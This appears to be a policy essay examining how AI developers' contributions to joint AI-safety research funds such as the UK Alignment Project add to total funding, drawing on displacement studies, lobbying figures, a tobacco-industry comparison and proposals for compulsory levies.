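Joint funds often advertise that one backer's money attracts more. The nearest good evidence comes from matching gifts, in which a large donor promises to add to whatever smaller donors give. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested matching gifts in letters from an American civil liberties group to its 50,083 previous donors. A random third got an ordinary letter, and the rest got the same letter with an offer from a "concerned fellow member" to add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar they gave. The researchers counted gifts over the next month.

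| Offer | Share who gave | Given per letter | Match money per letter | Extra giving per dollar of match money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | | |
| $1 for each $1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $0.94 | 13 cents |
| $2 for each $1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $2.05 | 10 cents |
| $3 for each $1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $2.81 | 4 cents |

Offering a match raised giving by 19 per cent, but a more generous match did no better than a simple one, since the differences between the three offers were within the range of chance. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows that even under the cheapest offer, each dollar from the matching donor drew only 13 cents from other people that they would not have given anyway. Those 13 cents were the whole gain if the matching donor would have supported the group regardless, but the gain was $1.13 if the donor gave only because of the match.

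The match raised giving from 69 cents a letter to $1.06 in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, and made almost no difference in other states. The average gift was about $44, and the experiment left out anyone who had ever given more than $1,000, so it is weak evidence of whether a match would influence a company deciding on £5m. Karlan and List also describe a study by Stephan Meier in which Zurich students who received a match gave less in the long run than those who did not, so a match may partly bring forward gifts that people would have made later.

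### Does health aid replace governments' own spending?

Global health offers evidence on institutions with large budgets. When donors pay for clinics in a poor country, its finance ministry may spend less on clinics and more on roads. Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, looked for this in 111 countries between 1995 and 2006. They calculated each government's own health spending by subtracting the health aid it received, including grants from Gavi and the Global Fund, from its total health spending. They estimated how this spending changed with aid, allowing for national income, the size of government, HIV prevalence and debt relief.

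Each extra dollar of aid paid to governments was associated with a fall of between 43 cents and $1.14 in their own health spending, while aid sent through charities and other non-government bodies was associated with a rise.

The World Health Organization's figures were missing for 35 per cent of cases, and for 44 per cent in low-income countries, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. If a donor records a payment to a government that never appears in the government's accounts, the subtraction also makes the government's own spending look too low in the years when aid was high. Lu and colleagues used a method meant to deal with this.

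That method became the main point of dispute. It uses earlier values of the same variables, called instruments, to separate causation from correlation, and a standard test checks whether the instruments are sound. With too many instruments, the test rarely finds a problem. David Roodman, who obtained the data nearly two years after publication, reported in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012) that the instruments began to fail the test when he reduced their number. He accepted that high aid and low domestic spending went together. But donors may send more aid to countries whose governments spend little on health, in which case the aid would not be the cause of the low spending.

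In May 2012, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid offered another critique, arguing that a few unusual countries drove the result, but they had run a different calculation from the one they described. The corrected calculation gave an effect similar to the original, and they withdrew the essay in Batniji and Bendavid (2012), *Retraction*. In Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, the original team estimated displacement at 46 cents per dollar, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 67 cents. The team acknowledged that nobody knew where the displaced money went.

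The amount displaced probably varies a lot. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, cite an earlier estimate that each dollar of aid displaces 14 cents in low-income countries. They also cite American research in which state and local governments diverted between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar they received from a higher level of government. A study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand found that governments spent more of their own money on HIV when donors did. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that aid which extends an existing programme may displace less than aid for something the government already pays for.

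The most recent estimate appears smaller. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026) covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. A 1 per cent rise in health aid given through governments was associated with a 0.026 per cent fall in governments' own health spending the next year, with both measured relative to the size of the economy. At the sample's average spending levels, that is roughly 16 cents less government spending for each extra dollar of aid. If the extra aid were permanent, the loss would grow to about 50 cents, close to the older figure, because the model carries part of each year's change into the next. Both conversions are rough, and the effect disappeared when the researchers measured spending per person instead.

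These studies suggest that when a recipient controls the money, some displacement is normal but complete displacement is unusual. They find displacement mainly where governments handle the aid. Federspiel and Borghi, like Lu and colleagues, found no fall in domestic spending when the aid bypassed the government. A finance ministry can adjust its spending for money it knows about. By analogy, company money that went through AISI's own budget would give the British Treasury more reason to trim its share than money that Renaissance Philanthropy paid directly to universities. AISI has not published its share of the Alignment Project, so outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

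### How many projects did OpenAI's £5.6m add?

When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, it said its money would pay for additional projects that AISI had already vetted. At an average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's £5.6m would pay for about 12.

That figure assumes that both subtracted terms in the formula are zero. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | OpenAI would otherwise have spent | Other funders would otherwise have spent | Net addition | Projects |
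|---|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement | Nothing | Nothing | £5.6m | About 12 |
| Other funders would have covered half | Nothing | £2.8m | £2.8m | About 6 |
| OpenAI would have put half into its own outside grants | £2.8m | Nothing | £2.8m | About 6 |
| Other funders would have covered half, and OpenAI a quarter | £1.4m | £2.8m | £1.4m | About 3 |
| Other funders would have covered half, and OpenAI all of it elsewhere | £5.6m | £2.8m | −£2.8m | About 6 fewer |

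The net effect in the last row can be negative because the gift would have moved OpenAI's money from one set of alignment researchers to another while letting the other funders keep £2.8m. If those funders spent the £2.8m on other alignment research, the net effect would be zero.

The record suggests that OpenAI's grant displaced little money from other funders. Geoffrey Irving was still appealing for funders in late November 2025, and the new money that arrived by February, including OpenAI's, was less than he had asked for. According to Business Today, OpenAI announced its grant on 19 February, the day before the UK AI Security Institute named the winners. Any other funders ready to pay for the dozen projects OpenAI funded had almost three months to come forward.

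But money may not have been the only limit. The panel turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals. If those proposals were weak, an extra £5.6m might have had few good projects left to pay for, and some of it would have replaced money already in the fund. If they were good but the fund lacked the money for them, all of the extra money paid for additional research. Irving's description of about 100 applications as "very promising" supports the second explanation, although he was trying to raise money at the time.

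The £450,000 average is also only a rough guide to how many projects OpenAI's money paid for. If the £27m includes all £5m of Amazon's computing credits, the average cash grant was at most about £367,000, and OpenAI's £5.6m would pay for about 15 projects. At the £300,000 or so implied by Irving's appeal, it would pay for nearly 19. Any venture capital in the total would lower the average grant further. Projects also range from £50,000 to £1m, so the £5.6m might have paid for six large projects or several dozen small ones. If the funders worked down a ranked list, the extra projects came from the bottom, so the dozen that OpenAI added may have been a little less promising than the average.

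### What companies fund on their own

It is hardest to estimate what OpenAI would have done without the Alignment Project. Its spending on its own researchers is not a good baseline. OpenAI argued that AI companies are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can pursue conceptual ideas that would matter if today's methods stopped working. If so, an extra £5.6m for its internal teams would have paid for different research.

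OpenAI's grants to outsiders are a better baseline. In December 2023, seven weeks after the launch of the AISF, OpenAI announced $10m in Superalignment Fast Grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, who was also backing the AISF. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2m, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment. The subjects included interpretability and scalable oversight, which the Alignment Project later supported too. So before OpenAI contributed $7.5m to the Alignment Project, it had already run a larger programme of its own on some of the same subjects.

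The team behind those grants broke up in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. That makes it more likely that the money for the Alignment Project filled a gap OpenAI had left, rather than coming out of a running programme. But by 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had promised $25bn for health and AI resilience, without a timetable. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the foundation will give more than 30 times the Alignment Project grant in 2026 alone. If even a small part of that goes to independent alignment research, some of the same teams might have received OpenAI money within a year or two without the grant.

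Other developers also pay outsiders directly. Since late 2024, Anthropic has run a fellowship that pays people outside the company to do safety research for several months, with its staff as mentors. Amazon gave ten university teams $250,000 each for a contest on the security of AI coding assistants. In these programmes, unlike in a joint fund, the company picks the topics and the people, and often gains recruits as well as results.

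A company with a fixed budget for outside research might well pay for its share of a joint fund by shrinking a programme like these. Its contribution would then move money from projects the company chose to projects AISI shortlisted. That could be an improvement even if total funding did not rise, because the research would depend less on what the company wanted to know. None of the four companies in the Alignment Project has published a yearly total for its outside safety grants, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company's grants fell when it joined.

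### Who should pay first?

If another funder would have paid anyway, a donor's gift adds little, so each donor has a reason to wait and see what others do. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, called this the "giver's dilemma" in 2014. The problem arises in AI safety because one donor, Coefficient Giving, provides most of the philanthropic money. A small donor can reasonably suspect that Coefficient Giving will fund any good project the small donor turns down.

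Suppose two donors each value a £1m project as much as £1.5m of the other things they could fund. A donor gains £500,000 in value if it pays alone, £1m if the two split the cost, £1.5m if only the other pays, and nothing if neither pays. If neither knows the other's plans, the only equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy is for each to offer the money with 50% probability. The project then gets nothing a quarter of the time, although both donors want it, and each donor gains £750,000 on average, compared with £1m if they agreed to split the cost.

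Donors who favour waiting point out that it lets them fund more with the same money, and that a larger funder's checks will tell them whether the project is sound. The main reply is that the larger funder may never examine the project, since Coefficient Giving is short of staff time. If nobody there has time to examine a project, a smaller donor's gift adds nearly its full value. Waiting also delays the researchers. The Alignment Project announced its results three months late, and a person with another job offer may not be able to wait that long.

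There is also some evidence that early gifts attract other donors. Karlan and List report an earlier experiment by John List and David Lucking-Reiley that tested seed money, which is given unconditionally before an appeal begins. A larger sum of seed money sharply raised the number of donors and the average gift. Another experiment used 3,000 letters to Sierra Club supporters, and seed money seemed to work better than a match, though the estimates were imprecise. A lead gift may persuade others that someone has checked the project.

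Jaan Tallinn's fund often makes part of a grant conditional on the recipient raising money elsewhere. If the fund enforces the condition, other donors have a reason to give, but a good project can lose the money because it is bad at fundraising. If the fund would have paid the full grant regardless, it misleads donors who give because of the condition.

Lightcone Commons tries to remove funders' incentive to hold back through its rule for sharing costs. A joint fund can do the same if its members commit at the same time. The Alignment Project's backers committed at different times, and OpenAI joined after the shortfall was public. If AISI holds another round, each of its partners will know that a company stepped in late last time, and may wait for that to happen again.

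## What do AI developers gain from small contributions to joint funds?

OpenAI's $7.5m was about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money but under 0.04 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue. The company's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), put that revenue at more than $20bn for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. For someone earning £40,000 a year, the same share would be about £15.

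Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it overstates what a fast-growing company earned over the year. According to accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and reported by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07bn, which makes the grant 0.06 per cent of it. OpenAI spent $5.73bn on sales and marketing in the same year, or $7.5m about every 11 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) implies that by the summer of 2026 the company was taking in $7.5m roughly every 100 minutes. But it had an operating loss of almost $21bn in 2025, so it had no profits to give away.

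The four companies behind the AISF have not published how much each contributed. Even if they had split the whole $10m equally, Microsoft's $2.5m would have been less than 0.001 per cent of its revenue of about $282bn in the 2025 financial year.

### Research money and political money

Political spending is a fairer comparison than revenue, since companies choose how much to spend on both politics and research grants. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, an American nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, puts federal lobbying spending in 2025 at $16.62m for Google's parent company, $10.1m for Microsoft and $2.99m for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $3.1m, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Together, the four companies behind the AISF spent $32.8m in one year, more than three times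 the fund's total since 2023. Much of Google's and Microsoft's lobbying was unrelated to AI safety.

OpenAI, however, spent less on federal lobbying over 21 months than on its single grant to the Alignment Project. It spent $2.22m in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and $1.53m in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which brings the total since the start of 2025 to $6.74m. That total leaves out state lobbying and general public relations, but it makes it harder to argue that OpenAI gives very little to research while spending heavily on lobbyists.

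Election campaigns and advocacy groups get far more:

| Spending | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| AISF, total since 2023 | Over $10m | Four AI companies and four charitable donors |
| Alignment Project, first round | About $36m | 16 backers, including OpenAI's $7.5m |
| Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups | $125m | Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
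| Public First Action, an advocacy group | $40m in 2026 | Anthropic |
| Meta's campaign groups for state elections | $65m, of which Meta later got $25m back | Meta |
| One primary election in New York, June 2026 | $21.3m | Leading the Future and its rival, Public First |

The Leading the Future figure comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and Anthropic's from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* covers Meta's original spending, and Anastasakos (2026) covers the refund in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. The figure for the primary comes from Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. In that race, the two networks spent twice the AISF's total opposing or supporting Alex Bores, a co-author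 of New York's AI safety law, with Leading the Future against him and Public First for him. He lost to a rival who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Anthropic's $40m went to a group that wants stricter regulation, and is more than all 16 backers together put into the Alignment Project's first round. Anthropic barred the group from using the money to influence elections. Anthropic's critics argue that it wants rules that would hold back its competitors, which the company denies. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. OpenAI's president gives it money, but OpenAI is not among its listed donors. The companies that share the AISF, and the people who run them, are therefore on opposite sides of the main political argument about AI, so it is unlikely that all the companies joined for the same political reason.

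None of this spending has been an obvious success. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If he is right, a company might gain more by spending $7.5m on a research grant that ministers welcome than on more campaign advertising.

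### What the money buys

Small contributions bring AI companies benefits beyond a better image. OpenAI acknowledged that AI companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research. For a company that might one day depend on outsiders' ideas, $7.5m is a small amount to spend on developing them. The Alignment Project's licence to the results may also let its backers use them. Companies can also learn which academics are doing good work and hire them.

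A safer product should also sell better. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made this argument when the UK government announced the new money in February 2026: "We can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it." He called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption. Alignment research that removes this barrier helps the public and brings the companies customers.

Critics worry most about the legitimacy developers gain. The UK government put OpenAI and Microsoft in the headline of its announcement, ahead of public bodies and charities that had backed the programme from the start. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, called the two companies' support "invaluable", although the government did not publish how much Microsoft was giving. The announcement also listed the companies beside the Canadian and Australian backers and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.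 Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quoted two ministers and OpenAI but no critics.

The deputy prime minister's thanks to OpenAI are more convincing than an advertisement in which the company called itself responsible would be, because he does not work for it. OpenAI provided a fifth of the money but could associate itself with all of it, writing that its contribution helped make the programme "one of the largest dedicated funding efforts for independent alignment research to date".

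Small contributions may affect policy in developers' favour. Ministers who have praised a company in public may find it more awkward to regulate it. Legislators considering a compulsory charge may conclude that the companies already pay. The scientists who know most about the risks may criticise a donor less sharply, even if nobody asks them to.

There is some evidence for the second step. In 2023 the Forum's members presented the AISF as part of keeping the voluntary promises they had made at the White House, so the fund did serve as evidence that a voluntary approach was working. The American government still prefers voluntary promises. In September 2026, executives from six companies, including three that back one or both of the joint funds (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls and outside audits.

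Each step of the argument is plausible, but the argument as a whole is unproven. Neither the British government nor OpenAI mentioned regulation in the February announcements, and nobody has shown that either fund changed a law or stopped one. The effect may also be small because few people outside the field have heard of the Alignment Project.

### The tobacco comparison

The best-known precedent for competitors sharing a research fund is the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In December 1953, after researchers produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It announced a joint research committee and promised that the committee would have a scientist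 of national standing as its head and an advisory board of scientists from outside the industry.

The scientist was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, kept funding research until the companies closed it under their 1998 settlement with American states. Many grants went to capable university scientists and produced sound papers, but much of the work was on the general biology of cancer rather than smoking. Lawyers chose some projects because they would be useful in court. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, and treated the research body as part of the scheme.

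Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla applied this history to technology companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). The title plays on Philip Morris's Whitecoat Project, which recruited scientists to question the evidence on second-hand smoke. They argued that funding academics helps a technology company look socially responsible, influence universities and what individual scientists study, and find academics whose views are useful to it. They also found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies.

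That figure measures how common the funding is, not its effects. The paper does not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones, as medical researchers have done for drug trials. It also predates both joint funds. Of the four purposes, looking responsible fits the joint funds best. The others fit the Alignment Project poorly because a government team wrote its agenda and drew up its shortlist. They fit the AISF a little better because its members chose evaluations as the subject and an industry body now runs it.

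Rival companies set up both the tobacco committee and the AISF when the public was alarmed about their products. The AISF launched a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Both bodies promised independent advisers. They also both paid for real science at universities, so the quality of the research is a poor test of a fund's purpose.

The largest difference from the tobacco case is what the companies have told the public. In their 1954 statement, the tobacco companies wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company that openly admits a danger has no need to pay scientists to doubt it. The AISF also paid for tests of whether the funders' own models could help with biological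 and cyber attacks, whereas the tobacco committee tended to avoid the equivalent question about cigarettes.

However, a company that admits a risk still has an interest in how people respond to it. Tobacco companies used research to argue that the danger was unproven, so nobody needed to act yet, while an AI company could use it to argue that experts are dealing with a real danger, so nobody needs to limit the product. The AI company's argument may be correct, but if it were wrong it would be more dangerous than the tobacco companies' argument, because it would reassure people who already take the risk seriously. Warnings about extinction can also make a product sound powerful and draw attention away from complaints about jobs or data centres.

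Abdalla and Abdalla pointed out that the most damaging evidence against the tobacco companies came from internal papers that lawsuits forced them to release decades later. No comparable papers about the AI funds are public, and we can infer little from their absence. For now, the comparison with tobacco is a good reason to watch for warning signs, such as lawyers choosing projects or a fund avoiding the most obvious question, but it is weak evidence that the AI companies are acting in bad faith.

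### Does corporate charity follow political interest?

Economists have studied what companies gain from ordinary charitable giving. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (*American Economic Review*, 2020), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues tracked grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies to nonprofits in each congressional district. When a district's representative joined a committee that dealt with a company's business, the company's foundation gave more there. When the representative left Congress, giving fell for a time. Donations from the companies' political action committees, which fund candidates openly, followed the same pattern.

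One study estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. That amount was 2.5 times what the companies gave through political action committees and about a third of what they spent on federal lobbying. The study gives no reason to think the rest of their giving was politically motivated.

*Hall of Mirrors*, a related paper by Bertrand and others, found that shortly after receiving a company's gift, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same proposed federal rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. A regulator who read both might have thought that two independent organisations agreed.

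The Alignment Project is an unusual case for this kind of research because its grants do not go to any politician's district, and a grantee such as a Stanford mathematician is unlikely to write to a regulator about AI liability. But the programme belongs to the British ministry that leads on AI policy, so AI developers that contribute are giving to a body whose decisions matter a great deal to them. Some AISF grantees, such as Apollo Research, take part in policy debates. Anyone could repeat the *Hall of Mirrors* test on them by comparing their comments on AI laws before and after a grant, and with those of similar groups that took no company money. With only 11 grants the result would be rough, but a larger study could include the companies' own grant programmes.

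### The case for taking the money

The strongest reply to the critics is that OpenAI's money probably paid for research projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Some grantees could also get computing credits that a university department would struggle to afford. The source of funding doesn't affect whether a theorem about how two AI systems might collude is true, and other mathematicians can check the proof.

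Refusing company money would not rid the field's funding of conflicts of interest. Much of the charitable funding comes from people who own shares in AI companies, and a government that hopes AI will make the economy grow also has reason to prefer reassuring results.

If critics are harshest on companies that fund safety research, companies will learn that giving nothing is safer. Meta is not among the named backers of either fund, and it put $65m into state elections in one year. Thanking donors publicly is also normal. Universities name buildings after donors, and few people think this corrupts the teaching.

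Even if defenders and critics agree on all of this, they could still disagree about whether the gifts make binding rules less likely. Suppose the rule were a compulsory charge of 0.1 per cent of revenue to fund safety research. If OpenAI's $7.5m lowered the chance of such a charge by more than 1.4 percentage points, safety research would lose more money on average than it gained. This estimate counts five years of the charge on OpenAI and Anthropic, which together take in about $108bn a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. The charge would raise $108m a year from them, or $540m in total. The Straits Times warns that the two companies calculate revenue differently.

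That is a low threshold, but there is no evidence on whether one grant has any such effect. The gift might even have the opposite effect, because a well-run programme shows legislators how a government can spend the industry's money sensibly. The calculation also assumes that the proceeds would fund research on top of existing government spending, which finance ministries do not always allow.

### Making companies pay

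Britain has already replaced voluntary research funding from one industry, gambling, with a compulsory levy. The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers charge gambling companies for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but for almost 20 years ministers relied on donations, mostly to a charity. Each company chose how much to give, and the government found that some had given as little as £1. Since April 2025, operators have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out winnings. The government expected the levy to raise about £100m a year, with a fifth going to research through UK Research and Innovation, which also backs the Alignment Project.

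Donations supported treatment and research for years when no levy existed, but they may also be one reason ministers took so long to use their existing power to impose one.

In Italy, drug companies pay 5 per cent of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors into a fund that supports, among other things, independent drug research. The European Union charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. In 2025, an EU court annulled the first fee decisions because of how the Commission had set the method for calculating the fee. Meta had complained that loss-making platforms paid nothing.

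Several people have proposed something similar for AI. In *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that governments could take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from using AI models and redistribute it. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that AI companies would pay into, mainly for workers and infrastructure. Only the first proposal is about safety research, and it would let companies spend the money on their own staff.

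The table applies the different rules to OpenAI's accounts for 2025:

| Rule | OpenAI's bill |
|---|---|
| Its actual grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5m, once |
| 0.1% of revenue | $13m |
| Britain's top gambling rate, 1.1% of revenue | $144m |
| Italy's rule, if it covered all sales and marketing | $287m |
| Amodei's 3% of revenue | $392m |
| A third of research and development | $6.4bn, including work inside the company |
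| The EU's 0.05% of net income | Nothing, because OpenAI made a loss |

The last row shows how much depends on what a levy measures. A levy on profits would miss OpenAI while it is growing fastest. A levy on revenue would be harder to avoid, but officials would have to separate AI from everything else that Google and Microsoft sell, and a British levy could probably reach only sales in Britain. A levy on computing used for training would track the risk most closely, but would require new reporting.

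A levy would reach companies that give nothing, and a company could not withdraw if it disliked a finding. Ministers would also have no reason to thank companies for paying it. But research funding would grow with the industry that the research might need to restrain, and a safety institute could come to depend on that money. Drug company fees already pay for about two-thirds of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews, and critics of the agency often object to this funding. Passing a law also takes years, which would delay the research.

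Companies could adopt a fixed rate without a law. If the developers in a joint fund each agreed to pay 0.1 per cent of revenue, then at current sales OpenAI and Anthropic alone would contribute three times as much each year as the Alignment Project's first round. A published rate would also show when a company had paid less than its share. Nobody can tell today whether Microsoft has. But any company could leave, and those with the least interest in safety would probably never join.
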